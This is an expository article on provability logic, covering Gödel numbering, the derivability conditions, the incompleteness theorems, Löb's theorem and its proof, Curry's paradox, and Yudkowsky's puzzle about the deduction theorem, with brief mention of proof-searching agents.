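# Provability logic and self-reference: what a formal system or agent can prove about its own proofs

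## What does it mean for a formal system to talk about its own proofs?

Provability logic is a branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. It takes its notation from modal logic, the logic of words such as "necessarily" and "possibly", in which □φ (read "box phi") means "necessarily φ". In provability logic, □φ instead means that φ has a proof in some fixed system. Kurt Gödel suggested this reading in 1933, two years after publishing the incompleteness theorems, and researchers in several countries worked out the central results in the early 1970s. Philosophers disagree about what necessity and knowledge are, but provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single, unproblematic meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out.

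The results are also relevant to idealised agents, meaning programs that choose actions by searching for proofs. Such a program may need to prove things about a successor that reasons by the same rules, or about another program whose source code it has. Every case relies on the same groundwork, which begins with how a theory about whole numbers can contain sentences about its own proofs.

### Theories, axioms and proofs

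A formal theory has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Its language contains the symbol 0, the symbol S for "plus one", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the logical signs ¬ (not), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). The number 2 is written SS0 and the number 4 is written SSSS0, and such strings are called numerals. Under the standard interpretation, the variables range over the natural numbers and the signs have their familiar meanings, so every sentence is either true or false.

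PA has a few basic axioms, including x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). It also has the induction scheme, which gives one axiom for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. The scheme yields infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The most important rule is modus ponens, which takes A and A → B to B. In the proof that 2 + 2 = 4, the second axiom above turns SS0 + SS0 into S(SS0 + S0), and using it again gives SS(SS0 + 0). The first axiom then gives SSSS0. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, but finding one is harder, and no algorithm decides for every sentence whether PA proves it.

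A theorem of a theory is a sentence that has a proof from the theory's axioms alone. Both "PA ⊢ φ" and "PA proves φ" mean that φ is a theorem of PA, whether or not anyone has written down a proof. A sentence derived from a theory with an extra assumption need not be a theorem of that theory. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, writes Σ, A ⊢ B when B follows from the theory Σ together with the extra premise A.

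### From proofs to numbers

The sentences of PA are about numbers and not, on the face of it, about formulas or proofs. Gödel made it possible for them to describe formulas by giving each formula a code number, now known as its Gödel number. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* works through Gödel's own scheme. Each symbol gets a small number, with 1 for 0, 2 for S, 3 for + and 5 for =. The code of a string is the product of successive primes, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The string 0 = 0 yields the sequence 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. The code of SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 has 31 digits. A proof is a list of formulas, so applying the same method to the formulas' codes gives each proof a code as well. Other schemes also work, provided that a machine can compute a string's code and recover the string from it.

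Facts about symbols now become facts about numbers. In this scheme the variables have the codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶, …, so "n is the code of a variable" means "n = 2^(12 + 2y) for some y". The relation "d is the code of a proof in PA of the formula with code n" is far more complicated, but a machine can check it, and PA's language can express every relation a machine can check. Let Prf(d, n) be a formula that expresses this one. For any particular numbers d and n, PA proves Prf(d, n) if the relation holds and ¬Prf(d, n) if it fails.

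With ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of φ's code, the provability predicate is then easy to define:

□φ is the sentence ∃d Prf(d, ⌜φ⌝).

The formula □φ states that some number is the code of a proof of φ. The notation can mislead because the formula does not contain φ itself, but a numeral for φ's code, written as a long row of S's ending in 0. No rule of logic lets us infer φ from □φ.

Five things are now in play, and most mistakes about self-reference come from confusing two of them.

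| Expression | What it is | The case 2 + 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| φ | A sentence of arithmetic, a string of symbols | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 |
| φ is true | A fact about the natural numbers | Two and two make four |
| PA ⊢ φ | A fact about PA, stated from outside it | The short calculation above is a proof |
| □φ | Another sentence of arithmetic, about code numbers | "Some number is the code of a proof of SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0" |
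| PA ⊢ □φ | A second fact about PA, again stated from outside | PA has a proof of the sentence in the row above |

For 2 + 2 = 4, everything in the table holds. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos 1994) uses the same example: one can prove that two plus two is four, prove that one can prove it, and so on without end. For other sentences, some rows can hold while others fail. By construction, □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ, but a true sentence, with or without a box, may have no proof in PA.

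### The three derivability conditions

Almost everything in provability logic rests on three properties of the box.

- D1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Theorems are provably provable.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA proves that provability respects modus ponens.
- D3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves, of each sentence, that if it is provable then it is provably provable.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published a clumsier set of derivability conditions in 1939, and Martin Löb gave the list its present form in 1955. Books number the conditions differently. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) shows that neither set implies the other, although most authors treat the older set as an early version of Löb's.

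*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why PA meets all three. For D1, if φ has a proof with code d, then PA proves Prf(d, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation, and therefore proves that some number is the code of a proof of φ. For D2, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

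Unlike the other conditions, D1 is a rule stated outside the system: if φ has a proof, then so does □φ. Modal logicians call this rule necessitation. The implication φ → □φ, by contrast, is a sentence inside the system that means "if φ is true, then φ is provable". D1 does not establish this implication, because it applies only when φ has a proof. The implication has no proof when φ is the Gödel sentence, discussed below.

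Predicates other than provability also meet these conditions. For example, "is the code of a sentence" meets all of them trivially, because every φ is a sentence. The later arguments rely on these conditions and apply to any predicate that meets them.

### Consistency, soundness and Σ1-soundness

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence in its language that it does not prove. If ⊥ is a fixed absurdity such as ¬(0 = 0), the sentence ¬□⊥, called Con(PA), expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language.

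Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory of arithmetic is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Unlike consistency, which depends only on which strings have proofs, soundness also depends on what the theorems mean. A sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true. PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth.

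Many arguments need soundness only for Σ1 sentences. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has property P", where a finite calculation settles whether any given number has P. Formally, it consists of one or more ∃'s followed by a formula whose quantifiers are all bounded. A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. The sentence □φ is Σ1 because it means that some number codes a proof of φ, and whether a given number does so can be checked mechanically. So if PA is Σ1-sound and PA ⊢ □φ, then □φ is true, and therefore PA ⊢ φ.

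D1 goes the other way, and it too is an instance of a more general fact, Σ1-completeness, which says that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Tanaka (2024) explains in *Logic and Computation* that this holds because, if some number has the property P, PA can verify by calculation that this number has P, and the existence claim follows. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes D3 as the same fact proved inside the system. Nothing similar holds for ¬□φ, because although one number is enough to verify that a proof exists, no finite search through the numbers can verify that there is none.

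### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's sentence

The last tool is the diagonal lemma, which produces self-reference. Let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, expressing some property of code numbers. Then there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Logicians call D a fixed point of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds D by substitution. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x gives a sentence whose code has property A". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be B(k), the result of putting the numeral for k into B(x). D then states that putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k gives a sentence whose code has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), so that sentence is D itself. PA can carry out this calculation, so the equivalence is a theorem.

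People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking the phrase too seriously. The lemma shows that D and the sentence attributing A to D are provably equivalent, so they are true or false together, but it does not show that they mean the same thing.

Gödel's sentence G comes from applying the lemma to "is not provable in PA":

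PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

The first incompleteness theorem follows: if PA is Σ1-sound, it proves neither G nor ¬G.

Suppose PA ⊢ G. Then PA ⊢ □G by D1, and PA ⊢ ¬□G by the equivalence. So PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences.

If instead PA ⊢ ¬G, then PA ⊢ □G by the equivalence. □G is true because PA is Σ1-sound, so PA ⊢ G as well, and PA is again inconsistent.

G is nevertheless true, because it is equivalent to ¬□G and PA has no proof of G. Unprovability is relative to a system, though. Adding G to PA as an axiom gives a larger theory that proves G in one line, and that theory has its own Gödel sentence.

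The proof that G is unprovable assumed only consistency, while the proof that ¬G is unprovable assumed Σ1-soundness. Gödel originally assumed ω-consistency, which Tanaka notes is strictly stronger than Σ1-soundness. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence that a theory can neither prove nor refute as long as it is consistent. The theorem also requires little arithmetic. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved it for every Σ1-sound theory that has mechanically checkable axioms and contains a very weak fragment of arithmetic. They verified the whole argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

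G also shows that a theory can be consistent without being Σ1-sound. PA does not prove G, so adding ¬G to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory. But that theory proves □G, a Σ1 sentence that is false because PA has no proof of G.

PA also does not prove G → □G. The equivalence gives □G → ¬G, so PA would then prove G → ¬G and hence ¬G, which it does not. This is the promised case in which D1 holds as a rule but not as an implication. PA does not prove the converse, □G → G, either. Combined with □G → ¬G, it would give ¬□G and hence G, which PA also does not prove.

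In a 1933 paper, Gödel translated intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is true or false, into a modal system now called S4, and remarked briefly that one could regard provability as a modal operator. S4 has counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, but it also has the axiom □φ → φ, "if φ is provable then φ", known as reflection. Read as claims about PA, the instances of this axiom are all true, because PA is sound, but PA does not prove all of them, as □G → G shows. S4 is therefore not the logic of PA's provability. Logicians later found that logic, which is now called GL after Gödel and Löb.

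## When can a system prove that its own proofs are reliable?

PA does not prove every instance of reflection, □φ → φ, though all of them are true. In 1955, Martin Löb determined which ones it proves while solving a problem about a sentence that, unlike Gödel's, asserts its own provability.

### Henkin's question

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin published a problem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* about a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. He asked whether PA proves H or leaves it undecided. Either answer seems possible. If PA proves H, then □H is true, and so is H. If PA does not prove H, then H is false.

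Henkin asked specifically about a formula with code q that expresses that the formula with code q is provable. As Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), he did not ask about just any sentence equivalent to its own provability, since 0 = 0 is a trivial example. He also did not ask whether PA might refute H, probably because if PA refuted H, it would also prove ¬□H and therefore its own consistency.

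Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of exactly the codes of its theorems. Henkin suggested simple examples. Let t be the code of the sentence "t = t, or the sentence with code t is provable", and use "x = t, or x is provable" as the provability predicate. The sentence with code t is then a claim that it is itself provable, and PA proves it because t = t. For the second example, let t instead be the code of "t ≠ t, and the sentence with code t is provable", and use "x ≠ t, and x is provable" as the predicate. The sentence with code t is again a claim that it is itself provable, but PA refutes it. Both predicates are true of exactly the provable sentences, because the first adds only a sentence that is provable anyway and the second excludes only one that is not.

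In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to t" and "provable" are different properties, even if the same sentences have them, and that Kreisel had not settled the question for the ordinary provability predicate.

Löb showed that PA proves H, the sentence that asserts its own provability. This result holds for every predicate that meets the derivability conditions, however one codes formulas and constructs H. Halbach and Visser consider this independence exceptional among problems about self-referential sentences. Whether PA proves a sentence that asserts its own Σ1-truth, for example, depends on the coding and the method of self-reference.

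### Löb's theorem

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved something more general, in a form that the journal's referee had suggested:

If PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.

Henkin's question is a special case. The equivalence H ↔ □H includes □H → H, so PA proves H.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if PA proves C, it also proves that any sentence implies C. PA therefore proves □C → C for its own theorems and for no other sentences. This is surprising because □C → C seems modest. It means only that C is true if PA proves it, which leaves open whether C is true or provable.

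Take C to be 1 + 2 = 5. Because PA refutes this equation, the sentence "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" amounts to "PA does not prove 1 + 2 = 5". If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1 + 2 = 5. The theorem also applies to sentences whose status is unclear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could be turned into a PA proof of the conjecture itself.

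### The proof in ten lines

The proof uses an auxiliary sentence L. Applying the diagonal lemma to "if x is provable, then C" gives

PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C).

Löb first supposed that L is a theorem. PA would then prove □L by D1, and it would prove □L → C because that is equivalent to L. So it would prove C. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □L → □C. Combined with the hypothesis □C → C, this gives □L → C. But this is equivalent to L, so L is a theorem, and therefore so is C.

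The full proof below follows the numbering of Yudkowsky's cartoon. Every line is a theorem of PA, provided that line 2 is.

| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | The equivalence defining L, with D1 and D2 |
| 2 | □C → C | Löb's hypothesis |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □C | Lines 4 and 5 |
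| 7 | □L → C | Lines 6 and 2 |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | Line 7, with D1 |
| 9 | □L | Lines 8 and 1 |
| 10 | C | Lines 9 and 7 |

Line 1 means that L is provable if and only if □L → C is provable; it does not assert L itself. It follows from applying D1 to each direction of the equivalence defining L and then using D2 to distribute the box.

Line 8 follows from line 7 by D1, since □L → C has been proved and is therefore provable. This step is valid because we assume that PA *proves* □C → C, which makes line 7 a theorem. If we assumed only that □C → C is true, D1 would not apply. Overlooking this leads to a well-known false proof that 2 = 1.

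The argument also gives a procedure for turning any proof of □C → C into a proof of C. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) formalizes this with a scheme asserting that a computable function performs this conversion. The modal language cannot express that claim, because □C states only that a proof of C exists and provides no way to refer to the proof. *Theory Loebs_Theorem* is a computer-checked version of Löb's theorem, written for the proof assistant Isabelle and based on a theory of finite sets instead of PA.

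### The second incompleteness theorem

Let C be the contradiction ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). Löb's theorem becomes:

If PA ⊢ Con(PA), then PA ⊢ ⊥.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives it from Löb's theorem, using 0 = S0 as the contradiction.

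Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA ⊢ □C → C, and add ¬C to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□C, which states that PA does not prove C. PA can prove that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA + ¬C, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, which also applies to such extensions of PA, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. PA therefore proves C.

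The second incompleteness theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would not have been reassuring either, since an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes.

The theorem depends on how one expresses provability. In Rosser's variant, a sentence is provable only if it has a proof and its negation has no shorter one. For a consistent theory, this predicate is true of the same sentences as the ordinary one. Yet Q, a very weak fragment of PA, proves that 0 = S0 is not provable in Rosser's sense (an exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*). This does not contradict Gödel's result, because Rosser's predicate does not meet all three derivability conditions. Henkin's objection to Kreisel thus has a mathematical counterpart, since a theory can prove quite different things about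 two predicates that are true of exactly the same sentences.

### The version a system can prove about itself

Löb's theorem is a statement about PA, made from outside it. PA can also prove a corresponding statement, often called the internal or formalised version:

PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

In words, PA proves that if □C → C is provable, then C is provable.

Most of the work is already done, because line 6 of the proof above, □L → □C, does not depend on the hypothesis. It is a theorem of PA for every C, so by D1 PA also proves □(□L → □C). By D2, PA can chain implications inside the box, which gives

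PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □(□L → C).

Line 1 leads from □(□L → C) to □L, and line 6 leads from □L to □C. Together, these steps give the internal version. In this version □(□C → C) is only the antecedent of an implication, so D1 does not apply to it, because D1 applies only to sentences that PA has proved outright.

Dropping the outer boxes from the internal version is an easy mistake, and it produces the stronger claim (□C → C) → C. This claim is false whenever C is a false sentence that PA does not prove. In that case □C is false, so the antecedent □C → C is true, but the consequent C is false.

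The internal version later became the characteristic axiom of GL. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic. Löb's theorem can hold even when its internal version does not. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves the theorem from conditions in which a weaker principle replaces D3. The internal version does not hold in general when D3 is weakened this way, and the paper leaves open which formula should replace it.

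### Curry's paradox

The sentence L resembles the ordinary-language sentence that ends Löb's paper, "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be anything. Yudkowsky's example is "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Such sentences produce Curry's paradox, named after Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942.

Let Tr(K) mean "K is true", and let K be the sentence Tr(K) → A. The argument relies on the seemingly obvious principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it states, which gives Tr(K) ↔ K.

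1. If K is true, then Tr(K) → A, because that is what K states.
2. So if K is true, A follows. In symbols, Tr(K) → (Tr(K) → A) simplifies to Tr(K) → A.
3. But Tr(K) → A is K itself, so K holds and Tr(K) is true.
4. Therefore A.

The argument proves every sentence, and unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it doesn't use the word "not". Löb noted that it can therefore reveal inconsistency even in systems with no symbol for negation.

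The philosopher Graham Priest (Inference, 2021) finds the same structure in Löb's proof and Curry's paradox. They differ in what they assume about the predicate. Curry's argument uses a truth predicate and assumes Tr(A) → A for every A. Löb's uses a provability predicate, and the derivability conditions do not include □C → C. On their own they yield only □L → □C, which is harmless. To reach C, Löb's proof also assumes that PA proves □C → C for that particular C. If PA proved this for every C, Löb's argument would establish every sentence, just as Curry's does.

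On the usual view, Löb's proof is sound and Curry's argument shows that the principle about truth cannot hold for every sentence. Priest objects that the two cases differ in an important way. Those who restrict the principle about truth hold that some of its instances are not true, whereas every instance of □A → A is true and PA merely fails to prove some of them. An axiom system is supposed to capture the truths of its subject, so Priest would like one that proves all these instances. Such a system would have to block Löb's proof by giving up a rule of logic, either the simplification in step 2 or modus ponens. Some arithmetics without unrestricted modus ponens prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □A → A. They also prove some contradictions, which is a serious drawback for most purposes, although in their logic a contradiction does not imply everything. Nobody knows whether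 these systems prove Henkin's sentence.

### What the theorem rules out

In the 2008 post introducing his cartoon, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky summarised the result as "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This is correct if it means that a theory meeting the derivability conditions is inconsistent whenever it proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in that theory. Such a theory proves every φ, and proving the single instance □⊥ → ⊥ is enough to make it inconsistent.

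As a summary of Löb's theorem, however, the sentence is misleading, because a system can prove instances of □φ → φ without being inconsistent. PA does so for each of its infinitely many theorems φ. If someone found a PA proof of the instance for Goldbach's conjecture, it would follow that PA proves the conjecture, not that PA is inconsistent.

The summary is also too weak in one respect. A consistent theory cannot prove even one instance of its own soundness for a sentence it does not already prove, whereas the summary suggests that only the general claim is unprovable. Restricting the claim to simple equations such as X + Y = Z does not help because, as explained in the cartoon, that class includes 1 + 2 = 5.

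Löb's theorem also does not prevent other systems from proving that PA's proofs are reliable. The standard axioms of set theory prove every instance of □φ → φ for PA, as well as the general statement that all of PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers. Adding all the instances to PA as axioms produces a larger theory, which is consistent because the new axioms are true. However, the new axioms cover only proofs in the original PA, and Löb's theorem applies again to the larger theory and its own provability predicate.

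### The search for a proof without L

Many readers can check the ten lines and still not see why the theorem is true, largely because L is so artificial. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, ran into this difficulty when they used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to predict how programs that read each other's source code would behave. They conjectured that one could do without L by letting the proof refer to itself, and offered this template as an open problem:

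1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

Andrew Critch publicised the problem in a November 2022 post, *Open technical problem*. He preferred such a proof because human documents often refer to themselves ("the aim of this post is…"), while isolated sentences rarely do.

A proof that nearly fits the template is easy to get from Löb's theorem. If PA proves □C → C, the ten-line argument gives a proof of C with some code number n. PA can verify that n codes a proof of C, conclude □C, and then use the assumption to derive C again. This is valid but explains nothing, because the proof with code n still uses L. Critch's challenge was to manage without that step. The first line of the template is the difficult one. If it verified the whole proof line by line, the proof would need at least three more lines than it has. The proof therefore has to refer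 to itself indirectly, and the diagonal lemma is the standard way to do this. Critch accepted that a solution would probably use the same machinery, but hoped to apply it to the proof instead of to a sentence.

Shorter proofs followed that still use a self-referring sentence. Critch's follow-up, *Löb's Lemma*, isolates the part of the argument that does not need the hypothesis. It adds the converse of line 6, □C → □L, which holds because C implies □L → C. Together they give □L ↔ □C, so L is provable exactly when C is. With this lemma, the rest of the proof of Löb's theorem takes six short lines.

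James Payor's post *A proof of inner Löb's theorem* (2023) proves the internal version directly, using a different sentence M such that M ↔ □(M → C). Since M is equivalent to a boxed sentence, D3 gives M → □M. D2 then turns □(M → C) and □M into □C, so M → □C. Conversely, C implies M → C, so □C implies □(M → C), which is equivalent to M. Hence M and □C are provably equivalent, and replacing M with □C in its own definition gives □C ↔ □(□C → C). The right-to-left direction is the internal version of Löb's theorem. A related result, now known as Payor's lemma, needs no self-referring sentence, but it starts from a different hypothesis and so does not solve Critch's problem either.

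## Why may a result proved under an assumption not be declared provable?

In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky presented an argument that 2 = 1 and asked readers to find the exact flaw. The argument uses Löb's theorem and the deduction theorem, by which PA alone proves A → B if PA with an extra axiom A proves B. The argument has four steps.

1. By Löb's theorem, we can prove C whenever we have □C → C.
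2. By the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C is therefore a theorem, for every C.
3. In propositional logic, (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y. So ¬□C → C, which means that every statement without a proof is true.
4. There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

Step 3 is correct, because if X is false, then X → Y holds automatically, and (X → Y) → Y gives Y. But the formula in step 2 is the internal version of Löb's theorem without its outer boxes. It is false whenever C is a false sentence that PA does not prove, so the mistake must come before step 3.

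The argument fails before step 4, although some readers blamed that step. They correctly noted that PA cannot prove that 2 = 1 has no proof without proving its own consistency. But PA refutes 2 = 1, so when C is 2 = 1, the formula ¬□C → C is equivalent to □C, the statement that PA proves 2 = 1. As one commenter replied, if PA had proved that formula, it would already have proved its own inconsistency.

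### Two diagnoses

Larry D'Anna, one of the readers who solved the puzzle, compared the exact statements of the two theorems. Here PA + A is PA with A as an extra axiom.

- Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.
- Deduction theorem: if PA + A ⊢ B, then PA ⊢ A → B.

The deduction theorem gives (□C → C) → C only if we can derive C from the assumption □C → C. Löb's theorem does not provide this derivation, because it applies only when PA proves □C → C without extra axioms. The wording of step 1 is ambiguous, since "we have □C → C" can mean that we have proved it or that we have assumed it.

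No such derivation exists when C is 2 = 1. PA does not prove 2 = 1, so □C → C is true. Adding a true axiom to PA gives a sound theory, which does not prove 2 = 1.

"If A is a theorem, then B is a theorem" is a weaker claim than "A → B is a theorem". *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?* (Hakli and Negri, 2010) gives an example with two unrelated propositional letters, P and Q. Propositional logic does not prove P, so "if P is a theorem, then Q is a theorem" is trivially true. But P → Q is not a theorem.

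Yudkowsky wanted a different answer and told readers that an exact diagnosis had to mention one of the ten lines in the proof of Löb's theorem. Every line of that proof has the form "PA proves …". If we replace this throughout with "PA + (□C → C) proves …", line 2, Löb's hypothesis, holds trivially. If the other lines also held, the proof would derive C from □C → C and the deduction theorem would apply after all, so at least one of those lines must fail.

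D'Anna and another reader, Douglas Knight, both identified line 8. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, IssaRice goes through the proof again in the larger theory and gets the following result.

| Line | Formula | In PA + (□C → C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | Holds, as a theorem of PA |
| 2 | □C → C | Holds, as the new axiom |
| 3–6 | ending with □L → □C | Hold, as theorems of PA |
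| 7 | □L → C | Holds, but depends on the new axiom |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | Does not follow |
| 9–10 | □L, then C | Do not follow without line 8 |

In the original proof, line 8 follows from line 7 by D1, the rule that if PA proves a sentence, then PA proves that the sentence is provable. In the new version, PA + A proves line 7, but PA may not, and the box still means provability in PA. Line 8 would therefore require a different rule, that if PA + A proves φ, then PA + A proves that *PA* proves φ. D1 does not guarantee this. PA + A may prove sentences that PA does not, but none of these has the form □φ. Since A is true, PA + A is sound, so if it proves □φ, then PA proves φ, and by D1 PA proves □φ as well.

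If the box instead meant provability in the larger theory, line 8 would be correct, but line 2 would fail. The new axiom is that C is true if *PA* proves it, whereas the proof would need the stronger claim that C is true if PA + (□C → C) proves it.

D'Anna considered both diagnoses correct. Another commenter, Brian Jaress, objected that nobody should have to look inside a valid proof to explain why someone has misapplied its conclusion. The objection is fair to the argument as Yudkowsky stated it, because the exact statements of the two theorems are enough to show that step 2 does not follow. The failure of line 8 explains why Löb's own reasoning cannot justify that step either.

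### The case of a contradiction

When C is the contradiction ⊥, the assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(PA). The puzzle's formula (□C → C) → C then becomes Con(PA) → ⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent.

The auxiliary sentence L also turns into something familiar. By definition, L is equivalent to □L → C, which is now ¬□L, so L is a Gödel sentence. The important lines become:

- Line 6: □L → □⊥. If PA proves L, then PA is inconsistent.
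- Line 7: ¬□L. PA does not prove L.
- Line 8: □¬□L. PA proves that it does not prove L.

PA proves line 6, and PA + Con(PA) proves line 7. Both lines are true. Line 8 is false, because ¬□L is equivalent to L, so PA would have to prove its own Gödel sentence for line 8 to be true. Since PA + Con(PA) is sound, it does not prove line 8.

PA + Con(PA) does prove Con(PA), in a single line, since this is one of its axioms. This may seem to conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, but that theorem concerns a theory's proof of its *own* consistency, and the consistency of PA + Con(PA) is a different sentence. The larger theory is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes Con(PA), which means that PA proves □⊥. The two consistency statements are therefore:

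- Con(PA) is ¬□⊥.
- Con(PA + Con(PA)) is equivalent to ¬□□⊥.

By D3, PA proves □⊥ → □□⊥, so the consistency of the larger theory implies the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove the converse, which is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. This formula is reflection for the sentence □⊥, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the formula only if PA proves □⊥. PA is sound, so it does not prove □⊥.

### What provability means under an assumption

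The same reasoning applies to any assumption A. Write □ₐB for "PA + A proves B". By the deduction theorem, a proof of B in PA + A can be turned into a proof of A → B in PA, and modus ponens takes us back again. These conversions are mechanical, and PA can verify that they work. Hence

PA ⊢ □ₐB ↔ □(A → B).

Deriving B from A shows that the implication A → B is provable, but not that B is. By D2, □A → □B follows from the provability of the implication, so B is provable if A is. But an assumption need not be provable, even if it is true.

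Suppose we could put a box in front of anything derived from an assumption A. A follows from itself, so □A would also follow from A, and the deduction theorem would give A → □A for every sentence A. This fails when A is Con(PA). PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency, so Con(PA) → □Con(PA) is false, and PA, being sound, does not prove it.

In this case the illegitimate step even produces a contradiction. The internal version of Löb's theorem, with ⊥ for C, is □Con(PA) → □⊥. Turned around, it becomes

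PA ⊢ Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA).

PA + Con(PA) proves that PA does not prove Con(PA). If we assumed Con(PA) and then declared it provable in PA, we would contradict a consequence of our assumption.

Putting a box in front of the conclusion is safe if every assumption gets one too. If φ follows from a set of assumptions Γ, then □φ follows from the boxed versions of those assumptions. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) states this rule in a general setting that does not presuppose classical logic.

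If A is a Σ1 sentence, which means that a finite calculation can confirm it if it is true, then PA proves A → □A. Anything derived from A may therefore be declared provable under the assumption A itself, with no box added to A. This includes assumptions that already begin with a box, since □B → □□B is D3.

Zeman (1967), in *The Deduction Theorem in S4, S4.2, and S5*, used a similar idea for three modal logics. He allowed necessitation in a proof from hypotheses only if every hypothesis is "completely modalized", a condition that conjunctions of boxed sentences meet in all three logics. Zeman's example is that assuming □(p ↔ q) lets us exchange p and q anywhere, including inside a box, while assuming only p ↔ q does not. If the box means provability in PA, for instance, Con(PA) and 0 = 0 have the same truth value, since both are true, but only 0 = 0 is provable.

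Logics of knowledge need the same restriction. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) considers the assumption that agent 1 knows a proposition m. Since agents can only know what is true, m follows. It does not follow that agent 2 knows m, because the assumption does not determine what agent 2 knows.

### Does the deduction theorem fail in modal logic?

Logicians have disagreed about whether the deduction theorem holds for modal logic. Hakli and Negri trace an early debate about older modal systems to a 1946 paper by Ruth Barcan, and find that textbooks still contradict each other about modern systems. Brian Chellas's 1980 textbook leaves the proof of the theorem as an easy exercise, while several later works state that the theorem fails.

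Hakli and Negri traced the disagreement to the definition of a derivation from assumptions. Ronald Fagin and his co-authors, in their 1995 textbook on reasoning about knowledge, define it as a list in which each line is an axiom, the assumption A, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Necessitation is one of the rules, so □A, which in their book means "the agent knows that A", may directly follow A. Since A → □A is not generally a theorem, they conclude that the deduction theorem fails.

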